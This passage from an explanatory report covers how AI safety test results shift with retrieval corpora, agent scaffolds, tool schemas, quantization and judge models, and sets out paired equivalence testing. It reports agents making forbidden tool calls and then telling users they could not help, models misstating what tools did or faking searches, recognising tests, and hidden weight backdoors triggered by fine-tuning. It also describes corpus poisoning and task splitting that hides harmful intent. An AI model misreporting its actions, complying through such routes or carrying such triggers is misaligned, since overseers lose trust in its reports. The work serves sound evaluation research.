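Two other experiments show larger changes in how models rank. In Zhan and colleagues' tests on StrongREJECT, Mistral-NeMo had a harm rate of 1.9 percent without search, against 8.8 percent for Qwen 2.5 14B. When both could search, Mistral-NeMo's rate was 11.2 percent and Qwen's was 7.9 percent. With 313 requests, Qwen's lower rate with search could be chance, but Mistral-NeMo's loss of its earlier lead probably isn't. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini refused the smallest share of SafeArena tasks without retrieval, at 75 percent, and the largest share with Wikipedia, at 68 percent. Qwen 2.5 3B went from the highest refusal rate, at 90 percent, to the fourth highest, at 62 percent.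 The margins of error on these figures are wide enough to leave the exact order uncertain.

A test without retrieval can rule out a model that already gives many harmful answers. It is much less useful for choosing among models that refuse nearly every harmful request, which is the choice a careful buyer is likely to face.

### A corpus that keeps changing

Evaluators can fix a list of test questions, but the model's input also includes the passages the retriever finds, and the same question can return different passages after a customer uploads a folder. In the notation R(*w*, *c*, *P*, *J*), the documents belong to the configuration *c*, so an upload changes *c* even if the vendor does nothing.

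The figures for Llama-3-8B give a sense of how much this could matter. Let *p* be the share of harmful questions for which the retriever finds a harmful answer. The harm rate is then

*p* × 31.5% + (1 − *p*) × 7.9%

With Wikipedia, *p* was 5.3 percent and the harm rate was 9.2 percent. If a different corpus raised *p* to 20 percent, the harm rate would be 12.6 percent, and at 50 percent it would be 19.7 percent. This assumes the two rates don't change between corpora, but they may.

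Each customer of the office assistant has a different *p*. A chemical distributor's files will contain answers to more questions about toxic substances than a law firm's will. Refusals for lack of information are especially fragile because they can disappear once someone uploads the missing document. Anyone who can add to the corpus can also plant a document meant to mislead the model or give it instructions.

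Some agents change the corpus themselves by saving notes on past tasks and retrieving them later. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes cases in which harmless notes changed an agent's response from safe to unsafe. The notes recorded how to carry out an action, and the agent followed them in a setting where the action was dangerous.

With web search, the vendor doesn't control the corpus. In *SafeSearch* (a different paper from Zhan and colleagues' of the same title), Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked an agent 1,000 health questions with search off and on. Its yes-or-no answer changed on 46 of them, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. A refusal rate wouldn't capture any of these changes, and another month's search results might change different answers.

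A vendor can freeze a copy of the corpus to make a test repeatable, but the result will apply only to that copy. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided guessing what customers would upload by putting the dangerous passage directly in the model's input. This measures how often the model still refuses when it already has the answer. All five of their models gave more harmful answers in this condition than in any other.

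## Agent scaffolds and tool use

The search loop around the office assistant's model is a scaffold, which developers also call a harness. Two papers from October 2026 compare the same models with and without a scaffold, and their main results seem to conflict. In one, two common scaffolds hardly change average safety scores. In the other, a chemistry agent gives harmful answers to 72 percent of requests, compared with 2 percent for its model tested alone.

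### One request through three scaffolds

Suppose a user types "Find my ex-wife's new address and write her a letter from her bank asking her to confirm it." A model without an agent scaffold may or may not refuse this request.

In a reason-and-act (ReAct) loop, the model writes a thought about what to do next and then either answers or calls a tool. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. The model might search for the woman's name, read ten results, search again and then write the letter. It can refuse at any step, but by the last step the request is a single line above several pages of search results.

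In a scaffold with a critic, the model drafts a reply and then checks it under a different system prompt. If this check shows, for example, that the draft is a letter impersonating a bank, the model can revise it.

In map-reduce, the model first splits the task into sub-questions. Separate calls, known as workers, each answer one, and a final call combines the answers. One worker might get a question about looking up addresses in public records, and another a question about how banks word their letters. Neither worker's prompt shows that the two questions are connected. The final call may include the whole request, and the model could still refuse at that point, but the workers will already have produced usable answers to both questions.

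### Average scores under the three scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras compared these three scaffolds with direct calls to the model. The October 2026 revision replaces the figures he published in March. He tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, on four benchmarks, and scored 60,112 answers. BBQ tests for stereotyped answers, and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. The third benchmark tests for sycophancy, which here means siding with an opinion the user has just expressed. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench to test whether the model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones.

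With direct calls, 75.9 percent of answers were safe. The scaffolds changed that rate by the following number of percentage points:

| Benchmark | Reason-and-act loop | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Gringras set an equivalence margin of 2 points in advance. The loop and the critic both passed on the combined score, and map-reduce clearly failed. He built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, but the loss under map-reduce is still 5.6 points when Opus is excluded from the results.

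The critic passed partly because a loss on BBQ offset gains elsewhere. Some BBQ questions can't be answered from the passage, and the correct response is to say so. With a critic, accuracy on those questions rose from 96.8 to 98.6 percent, but accuracy on questions that the passage does answer fell from 84.9 to 67.9 percent. The critic seems to have made models less likely to give a definite answer, much as a strict system prompt makes them refuse more requests of every kind.

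The loop's result has a different weakness. The loop's only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt, and the scaffold called the model again only after a tool call. In about three quarters of the runs, the model used no tools and answered in a single call, much as it did without the scaffold, so a large difference would have been surprising.

The gain for map-reduce on XSTest and OR-Bench can also mislead, because three quarters of the requests are harmless and a model that refuses less of everything scores as safer. Switching from direct calls to map-reduce improved GPT-5.2's behavior on harmless requests, cutting its refusals from 57.1 to 37.1 percent. But it also cut Llama 4's refusals of unsafe requests from 94.4 to 83.2 percent, which is a change for the worse.

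### The missing answer options

BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy set are multiple-choice tests, and map-reduce tends to drop the answer options before they reach the workers. Gringras logged what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. The options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. Without them, workers answered open questions, and the final call, which did have the options, had to convert those answers into a letter.

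To test whether the missing answer options caused the loss, Gringras reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models with the options added to every worker's prompt. His counts add up to 854 safe answers out of 1,000 with direct calls, 681 with map-reduce and 784 with map-reduce and the options restored. Restoring the options therefore recovered about 60 percent of the loss overall, but 91 percent for Opus 4.6 and none for Llama 4. The new prompts also told workers to consider the options, so some of the recovery may come from that instruction. A small comparison with LangChain, a popular agent framework, gave a consistent result. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 28 points under Gringras's map-reduce but only 4 under a LangChain version whose workers also saw the original question.

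Gringras put 220 matched questions to five models in both multiple-choice and open form. The safe rate was higher for open questions, by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, scores were 9.2 points lower in open form. Format alone can therefore move a safety score by about 5 to 20 points, more than most of the scaffold effects in the table. It can also change which model looks best. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 had the best score in multiple-choice form, at 57.1 percent, and Opus 4.6 had the best in open form, at 75.0 percent.

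These gaps include the effect of the scoring change that comes with a new format. They can't alone explain the loss under map-reduce, because they go in the opposite direction. A more likely cause is a mismatch between the two steps: the workers answer a question that isn't scored, and the final call has to fit their answers to options they weren't given.

Gringras made a stronger claim in a February 2026 blog post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, where he called the scaffold finding a format finding and put the BBQ format gap at 16.2 points. The revision lowers that gap to 4.8 points and attributes only part of the map-reduce loss to the missing options.

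### Opposite shifts in two models

On the sycophancy test, models resisted the user's opinion in an average of 34.2 percent of answers under map-reduce, compared with 33.8 percent under direct calls. But Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0 to 32.2 percent, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0 to 29.8 percent. A vendor who relied on the average would miss a large change in either model.

Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. When Opus split up a task, half of its sets of sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, so the workers saw information that invites flattery. Opus resisted the user's opinion in 18.7 percent of those cases and in 46.0 percent of the rest. Llama 4 passed on such details only about a quarter of the time. Gringras did this analysis after the experiment, and it shows only a correlation. The user's opinion may have been harder to resist anyway on the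 questions that led Opus to mention politics.

Differences like these make it risky to summarize a model's safety in one number. Gringras estimated this risk with a generalizability coefficient, *G*. It estimates how much of the variation in models' average scores over several benchmarks and scaffolds reflects lasting differences between the models, rather than the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds. A value of 1 means that a ranking based on those averages would hold on other tests, and 0 means that it would not help predict results on them. His estimate is 0.251, with a confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

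The interval is so wide that the average could be useless or very good, and five models are too few to tell which. The February post reported *G* as 0.000 and treated that as proof that no combined score could be reliable. The new figure doesn't support that conclusion.

Gringras also calculated that the choice of scaffold explains 0.5 percent of the variation in his results, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1 percent. The scaffold figure is an average over every model and test, but DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score alone varied by 47.5 points across the four configurations.

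Gringras's benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal calibration, but not catastrophic misuse. The only harmful requests are 125 prompts from XSTest. Gringras deliberately left out tests of weapons and hacking because they could reveal new ways to attack models.

### Chemistry agents

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested a more dangerous kind of request. They took 50 prompts that ask how to change a chemical compound so that it does more harm, for instance by making it more toxic. They put them to four GPT models alone and inside five harnesses that other researchers had built for chemistry, biology and drug discovery. Each system answered every request three times, and three judges, all running on GPT-5.5, assessed the answers. With the requests submitted as written, these percentages received at least one harmful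 answer in three tries:

| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

With 50 requests, each one counts for 2 percentage points, so the small differences in the table mean little. The large ones are unlikely to be due to chance. Counting the best of three tries makes them look bigger, but they remain large when the tries are averaged. For GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent, the average harm rate per try was 50.0 percent, compared with 1.3 percent for the model alone.

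Added scientific ability does not seem to explain why some harnesses make a model more harmful. On 50 difficult science questions, STELLA raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 62 to 76 percent without making it more harmful. DrugAgent lowered its accuracy to 28 percent and had the worst safety result. Lee and colleagues say they don't yet know which parts of a harness are responsible.

GPT-6 Luna's average harm rate stayed below 3 percent, but it explicitly refused only 8.7 percent of the requests in DrugAgent, compared with 46.0 percent when used alone. Most of its other answers were evidently not harmful enough to count. Lee and colleagues warn that an agent whose answers are harmless only because they are technically wrong may become harmful as models improve. However, they detected refusals by keyword, and Gringras found that keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of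 his five exploratory findings. Chemists also did not check whether the answers judged harmful would work.

### Why the two studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from averaging. Across the 20 combinations of harness and model in the chemistry study, the harm rate rose by an average of 9.5 points, but the median change was only 1 point. A few large increases pulled up the average. Gringras's combined figures would hide that pattern, while Lee and colleagues report each combination separately.

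The kind of harm also differs. A three-option question about stereotypes hardly tests refusal, because every option is an answer, so a scaffold that weakened a model's refusals would leave most of Gringras's scores unchanged. The closest overlap is the unsafe XSTest prompts, which Llama 4 refused less often under map-reduce.

A calculator and a scratchpad add nothing that would lead a model to help with a crime, whereas the chemistry harnesses connect it to scientific software and data. The harnesses also include instructions their developers wrote for scientific work, while Gringras kept the benchmark's own instructions in most calls and told his critic to look for unsafe or biased answers.

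He tested the effect of such wording separately, using four calls in every case. With neutral instructions, BBQ accuracy changed by less than 4 points in all six models. When the instructions insisted on checking for bias, accuracy fell in every model, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. These models more often said that a question had no answer when it had one.

Differences in sampling and scoring widen the gap further. Gringras took one answer per question, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and mostly scored it by the letter the model chose. Lee and colleagues sampled three answers per request at temperature 0.6 and counted the request as harmful if any of the three was, which tends to give a higher rate than scoring a single answer.

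Nobody has run Gringras's scaffolds on the chemistry requests, or the chemistry harnesses on his benchmarks, so we don't know how much each cause contributes. The chemistry study is more useful to a vendor concerned about harmful requests, while Gringras's better shows how a scaffold can interfere with a test.

### The same model as chatbot and agent

Other researchers have compared the same model's refusals in chat and with tools. In an early example, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that access to search lowered refusals. Refusals also fell in nearly all the newer experiments, by anywhere from 2 points to more than 80.

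The smaller drops come from current commercial models. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on harmful requests that pair a picture with a question. When the models worked in a reason-and-act loop, where they could zoom in, label objects, read text in the picture or run code on it, the share of requests they failed to refuse rose in every model, by 5.7 points on average. The share rose from 14.6 to 16.8 percent for GPT-5.4, from 20.8 to 25.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 38.7 to 51.3 percent for GLM-5V-Turbo, which had the largest increase.

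What the tools returned made little difference. The failure rate was 34.2 percent with a fake zoom tool that returned the original picture and 34.0 percent with a real one. Takehi and colleagues suspect that tool results bury the request, as in the bank letter example. They show that models failed more often in runs with more tool calls, but this is weak evidence because a model that is going to refuse doesn't need to keep calling tools. Repeating the original request and picture just before the final answer was a better test, and it lowered the failure rate by 7.6 percent on average.

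The drop is much larger when the tools could carry out the harmful task themselves. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* compares refusals of tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful jobs for agents, as the setting changes from chat to tool use. These are the refusal rates for five of its eight open-weight models:

| Model | Chat | System prompt encourages tool use, no tools | Tools listed, told to reply in text | Told to make the tool call |
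|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

A system prompt written for an agent had little effect on refusal rates until the input also listed tools. The models' chat refusal rates are within a few points of one another, but they barely help predict which model will still refuse as an agent. Scoring also differed between settings, with a judge model labelling the chat replies and software checking for the relevant function calls in the tool settings. This difference may explain some of the drop in refusals, but it is unlikely to explain all 84 points.

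Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, trace much of the effect to how the input describes the tools. Developers normally list tools in a schema, a structured format that resembles computer code. On a different set of harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B refused 58 percent as a chatbot and 3 percent as an agent. The researchers also measured how well an internal signal of refusal separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. For this model the score was 0.927 in chat and 0.740 with the tool list. Rewriting the same list as plain text raised it to 0.885. Keeping the schema but replacing the tools' names and descriptions with nonsense words raised it only to 0.776. A chat input padded to the same length scored 0.916, so length was not the main cause.

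Pan and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to associate the schema with taking action. They used this idea to build a safeguard that assesses each request using a plain-text tool list before the agent receives the usual one. Across four models, it raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8 to 70.6 percent. A vendor who tests a model with a plain-text description of its tools but deploys it with the schema could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

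Another approach is to count the requests that a model refuses in chat but acts on with tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Behavior Beyond Text* for five open-weight models, using simulated tools for finance, healthcare, education and law. Of the harmful requests refused in chat, between 10 percent (Command R 7B) and 52 percent (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call. A system prompt with safety reminders cut the figure from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen3-14B.

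This measure counts flips in one direction only, so it can't show whether a model became less safe overall. Gemma failed to refuse 37 percent of the harmful requests in chat and made unsafe calls on 17 percent with tools. Failing to refuse in text is different from making an unsafe call, but these figures don't show that Gemma is more dangerous as an agent. Qwen failed to refuse 25 percent in chat and made unsafe calls on 54 percent with tools, which is much stronger evidence of greater danger as an agent. The versions with tools also name the tool to use, so the wording of the request changed along with the setting. Command R's low figure partly reflects how rarely it used tools. It made a call on 11 percent of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

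A judge that reads only the agent's final message can label a run a refusal even if the agent has already made a forbidden tool call, such as exporting patient records. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports 219 runs in which a model called a forbidden function and then told the user that it couldn't help. These runs occurred across six commercial and open-weight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, even with a system prompt that stressed safety. Most of the study's prompts used manipulative wording, so the count doesn't indicate how often this happens in ordinary use.

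Computer-use agents, which operate a screen as a person would, may depend on their scaffold even more. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports that agents running in a framework attempted about 95 percent or more of harmful tasks, however well the underlying model had been trained to refuse. Claude models running without a framework attempted far fewer. The study counts a task as attempted if the agent went ahead in any of three runs, which raises all the figures.

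A scaffold can also make a model refuse more often. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes a scaffold that has the model reason about safety before it acts and includes refusal among its available actions. GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused a harmful task without these additions, but with them both refused more than 90 percent and still completed 93 and 99 percent of harmless tasks. Some of that improvement comes from adding a way to refuse, since a model can hardly refuse in a scaffold that doesn't offer one. The office assistant would have the same problem if its search loop accepted only a search query or a finished answer.

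## How to test whether a result still holds after a change

The vendor of the office assistant can't predict its refusal rate from the developer's, so it has to run a new test. A single new score can also mislead, because even an unchanged model seldom gets exactly the same labels twice. The vendor can separate a real shift from this noise in five steps:

1. Decide how large a shift would matter, and write down that equivalence margin before collecting any results.
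2. Gather enough prompts to rule out a shift of that size, with separate sets of harmful and harmless requests.
3. Run every prompt under the old configuration, the new one, and a null, which differs from the old one only in a way known to be harmless.
4. Label all the responses with the same judge, and have people relabel a sample from each configuration without knowing which is which.
5. Compare the labels prompt by prompt, and test whether the shift lies inside the margin.

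### Paired prompts and the null

Some prompts draw harmful answers from almost any model, and others from almost none. If the vendor used different prompts for each configuration, chance differences between the prompt sets would affect the gap between the two rates. Using the same prompts removes most of this chance variation.

Suppose the harm rate is about 20 percent, and 60 of 1,000 prompts flip to harmful while 40 flip to safe. The shift is 2 points, with a standard error of 1.0 point. With two separate sets of 1,000 prompts, the standard error would be 1.8 points, and the vendor would need about three times as many prompts to match the paired test's precision.

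Pairing also shows changes that cancel out in the overall rate. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original, mostly on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The typical share of questions that flipped between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two models had identical accuracy, they got different questions right.

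The null shows how many flips to expect when nothing important has changed. Kaya used an 8-bit build as the null. For most other changes, a second run of the old configuration with new random seeds would work, provided the model samples its answers. If the null shows a clear shift, something in the test is unstable, and the vendor should find the cause before interpreting the other results. The null also gives a minimum flip rate for planning the size of the test. The real change will probably flip more prompts. In Kaya's tests, the 4-bit builds flipped roughly twice as many as the 8-bit ones.

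### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the vendor runs only 100 prompts, and seven flip to harmful while three flip to safe. If flips were equally likely in both directions, a split at least this uneven would occur 34 percent of the time, according to McNemar's test, the usual test for paired labels. The difference is therefore not statistically significant. The vendor would still be wrong to announce that the new configuration is as safe as the old one, because the 90 percent confidence interval for the shift runs from about −1 to +9 points, which is compatible with no change and also with a large increase in harm.

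A vendor can get a non-significant result by running fewer prompts. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) calls reading such results as "no difference" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. OpenAI came close to this mistake in the system card for GPT-5.5, where it wrote that the model "performs on par with GPT-5.4-Thinking" and that most regressions were not statistically significant. The lack of statistical significance is not enough to establish that the two models perform on par.

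Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test starts by assuming that the configurations differ. The standard method is two one-sided tests (TOST). With a margin of 2 points, one test assumes that the true shift is +2 points or more, and the other assumes that it is −2 points or less. If the vendor can reject both assumptions at the 5 percent level, it can conclude that the shift is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −2 and +2. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each test leaves 5 percent in one tail.

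A small or noisy test now fails instead of passing. A very large test can find a statistically significant difference that is still inside the margin, which means the shift is real but too small to matter.

These tests require a margin, which published claims rarely have. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None stated a margin in advance or included the question-by-question results a reader would need to check the claim.

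### Choosing the margin and the number of prompts

Evaluators have to choose the margin themselves, because no statistical rule determines it. Tomek and colleagues advise basing it on the consequences of acting on the result. Gringras chose 2 percentage points for his scaffolds and Kaya chose 5 for quantized builds, but either could be too wide for a model that is rarely harmful. If the assistant answers 0.3 percent of requests harmfully, a 2-point margin would allow a rise to almost 2.3 percent, nearly eight times as many harmful answers. Drug regulators avoid this problem by using a ratio. They treat two versions of a drug as equivalent when the confidence interval for the ratio of their measured averages lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

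With the margin fixed, the vendor can work out how many prompts to run. Each prompt contributes +1 to the total if it flips to harmful, −1 if it flips to safe, and 0 otherwise. When the true shift is zero, the standard error of the measured shift is √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the share of prompts that flip and *n* is the number of prompts. The confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side of the measured shift. In 80 percent of tests, the measured shift will fall within 1.282 standard errors of zero. The interval therefore fits inside the margin *m* in 80 percent of tests if *m* is at least 1.645 + 1.282 standard errors, which gives

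*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × *d* / *m*²

With 10 percent flips and a 2-point margin, this is 8.57 × 0.10 / 0.0004, or about 2,100 prompts. Other values give:

| Share of prompts that flip | Margin of 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,280 | 1,070 | 170 |
| 10% | 8,570 | 2,140 | 340 |
| 20% | 17,130 | 4,280 | 690 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. A true shift also increases the number, because the interval must then be narrower to fit within the margin. If the new configuration really is 1 point worse, the vendor needs about 6,200 prompts to have an 80 percent chance of showing that it is within 2 points of the old one.

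Singh's tables use 0.842 instead of 1.282. That value is correct for a test in one direction, but here it gives only about 60 percent power, so about four in ten tests of truly equivalent models would fail. His sample sizes need to be about 39 percent larger. For MMLU with a 2-point margin, that means about 3,000 questions instead of 2,164.

Many safety benchmarks are too small to establish equivalence within a tight margin. SORRY-Bench has 440 basic prompts, enough for a margin of about 4.4 points if results flip on 10 percent of them. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test of AI agents by government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission. South Korea's institute varied one agent's temperature from 0 to 1 and found no significant difference in safety. But the main exercise had only 156 tasks per language, and a single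 paired run of that size, with 10 percent flips, could not rule out shifts smaller than about 7 points. Repeating the tasks, as the Korean team did five times at each temperature, reduces sampling noise but doesn't make the tasks more varied.

### Rare harms

When a vendor sees no harmful answers to the most dangerous requests, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the true harm rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no harmful answers to *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so zero harmful answers to 300 prompts puts a 95 percent upper bound of about 1 percent on the rate. Bounding it at one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 prompts without a harmful answer.

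The rule assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter. Thirty answers to each of ten prompts don't count as 300 prompts, because they provide little information about other prompts. The rule also assumes a perfect judge. If the judge catches only 55 percent of harmful answers, finding zero in 300 puts the upper bound on the true rate at about 1.8 percent. And if both configurations give zero in 300, the new one could still produce harmful answers much more often than the old one, as long as both rates are below about 1 percent.

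### Scoring differences that look like shifts

In November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same open model on the same school mathematics problems, and their scores differed by more than 5 points. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) attributes the gap to token limits and to how each team's software extracted the final answer. After the teams fixed their code, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, close to the British 94.8 and the American 96.4. Singh found a larger effect on the same problems, where changing only the rule for extracting answers from identical output moved one model's score from 23.2 to 56.6 percent.

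Refusal tests can have similar errors. OpenAI investigated a score of 0.868 for hateful content in its GPT-5.5 tests and found that it came from requests to translate hateful text. The company's policies allow such translations.

Random variation can be as large as many of the effects evaluators hope to measure. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on ordinary question-and-answer data and tested 150 of the resulting versions on SORRY-Bench. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, one version of Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73 percent of the unsafe requests and another fulfilled 82 percent, so a developer who trained and tested a single version could have got either figure.

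Repeated tests of a single version also varied, usually more than repeated tests of the original model. In one run, a version of Llama scolded a user who asked for an insult aimed at Asian students, and in another it wrote the insult. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the Llama versions' average harm rate, but the results for different seeds overlapped so much that a study of one version could have found the opposite. Fraser and colleagues recommend repeated runs, even if that means testing fewer models. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that conclusions about the effects of further training can also change with the benchmark and the judge.

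### Checking the judge

Judge models are least reliable when they grade agents. In the joint exercise, people and two judge models separately decided whether each agent had behaved safely. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the people on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The judges were usually more lenient than the people. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask for clarification, people recorded a failure, while some judges recorded a pass because the agent hadn't finished the task.

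Part of the problem was that Seah and colleagues had instructed the judges to work out whether each task was malicious, which the evaluators already knew. The judges wrongly classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The French team wrote an alternative prompt to ask only what the agent had done.

A judge can hide a shift even if it makes the same errors under both configurations. If it catches a share *t* of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, then

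reported shift = (*t* − *f*) × true shift

With *t* at 60 percent and *f* at 5 percent, a true rise of 3 points appears as 1.65 points, inside a 2-point margin. A poor judge therefore makes equivalence easier to claim. To correct this, the vendor can multiply the margin by *t* − *f* before testing. Here that reduces the margin to 1.1 points and more than triples the number of prompts needed.

Estimating *t* and *f* requires human labels, and Kaya's study shows a way to use fewer of them. He relabelled every pair of replies that the judge had labelled differently under the two configurations, and a random sample of the pairs it had labelled the same, then weighted the results to represent all the prompts. The random sample is essential because a judge that misses the same kind of harm in both replies will record no flip.

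The human labels changed some of his conclusions. By the judge's labels, the 4-bit builds of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B were equivalent to the originals within 5 points when given the opening of a harmful reply. By the human labels, the interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7 points for Llama and from −10.8 to +0.3 for Qwen3-4B, so neither result established equivalence.

### Replaying real conversations

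Even a precise test can't show how a model will behave in use if the test prompts don't resemble what people ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tries to solve this problem. The researchers take a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off just after a user's message. A candidate model writes the next reply, and a judge model labels it. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the rate after release. Once the candidate model is public, the same judge labels its real replies.

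Replaying conversations also makes it harder for the model to tell that it is being tested. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labeled 99 to 100 percent of ordinary evaluation conversations as tests, but only about 5 percent of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on 6 March 2026, before the release. It improved its software afterwards and registered new forecasts on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the real outcomes. The main analysis uses the later forecasts, which were therefore blind to the results but not made before release. Some of them, per 100,000 replies, were:

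| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Misstating what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The largest error was in the last forecast, which was too low by a factor of 21. The results did not support the team's main registered hypothesis, which was that the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming every rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2.

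The method did better when behaviour changed a lot. Over three releases, 13 rates for prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused failures in the past, predicted the direction of seven. Only four of the 13 changes came from GPT-5.4, and the team analysed the other nine after the fact.

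To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This is a null test, because the rates in the replay should match those in real use. For the worst forecasts they didn't, so those errors came mostly from the simulation rather than from a change in what users asked. The developer's team suspects the main cause was that it generated replies with different software from the one that served ChatGPT, a difference it has since removed. If the simulation had matched real use perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

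Tools are harder to replay because an agent may edit files or send requests over a network, and letting an unreleased model do so on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For coding agents used inside OpenAI, the team had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge model asked to pick the real run out of a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. The figure rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give, after the team gave the simulator access to the original run, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. This shows that the simulated runs look realistic to a model, but it is weaker evidence that they predict how often an agent will misbehave.

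A vendor with its own logs could run a paired test on real requests by replaying each conversation under the old and new configurations. Before launch, it could use a public collection of chats. OpenAI's average forecast error was a factor of 2.44 with one such collection, WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. But ordinary traffic contains few dangerous requests, and Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million. The vendor would still need a separate set of harmful prompts.

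### What black-box tests cannot guarantee

All these methods are black-box tests, which examine a model's outputs but not its weights. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proved that no such test, even with unlimited queries, can guarantee how a model will behave after further training.

Different weights can produce identical outputs and still respond differently to training. For example, a tiny model might multiply its input by two weights in turn. Weights of 1 and 1 produce the same output as weights of 10 and 0.1 for every input, so an input of 1 gives an output of 1 in both cases. One training step on that input towards an output of 0, with a step size of 0.1, changes each weight in proportion to the other. The first pair becomes 0.9 and 0.9, and the output falls to 0.81. The second pair becomes 9.99 and −0.9, and the output falls to −8.99.

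Bakman and colleagues apply the same idea to the last layers of a neural network. They show how to rewrite the weights so that every output stays the same, but a single training step on chosen data, however harmless, produces a chosen forbidden output. The proof assumes that:

- the final part of the network consists of two linear layers with spare capacity
- the update is one step of gradient descent on those layers alone, using squared error
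- the model makes some error on the new data, and the new data and the forbidden input are related in a way that lets the step affect that input, but are not so alike that the rewriting has no freedom

The researchers say that the argument extends to other measures of error.

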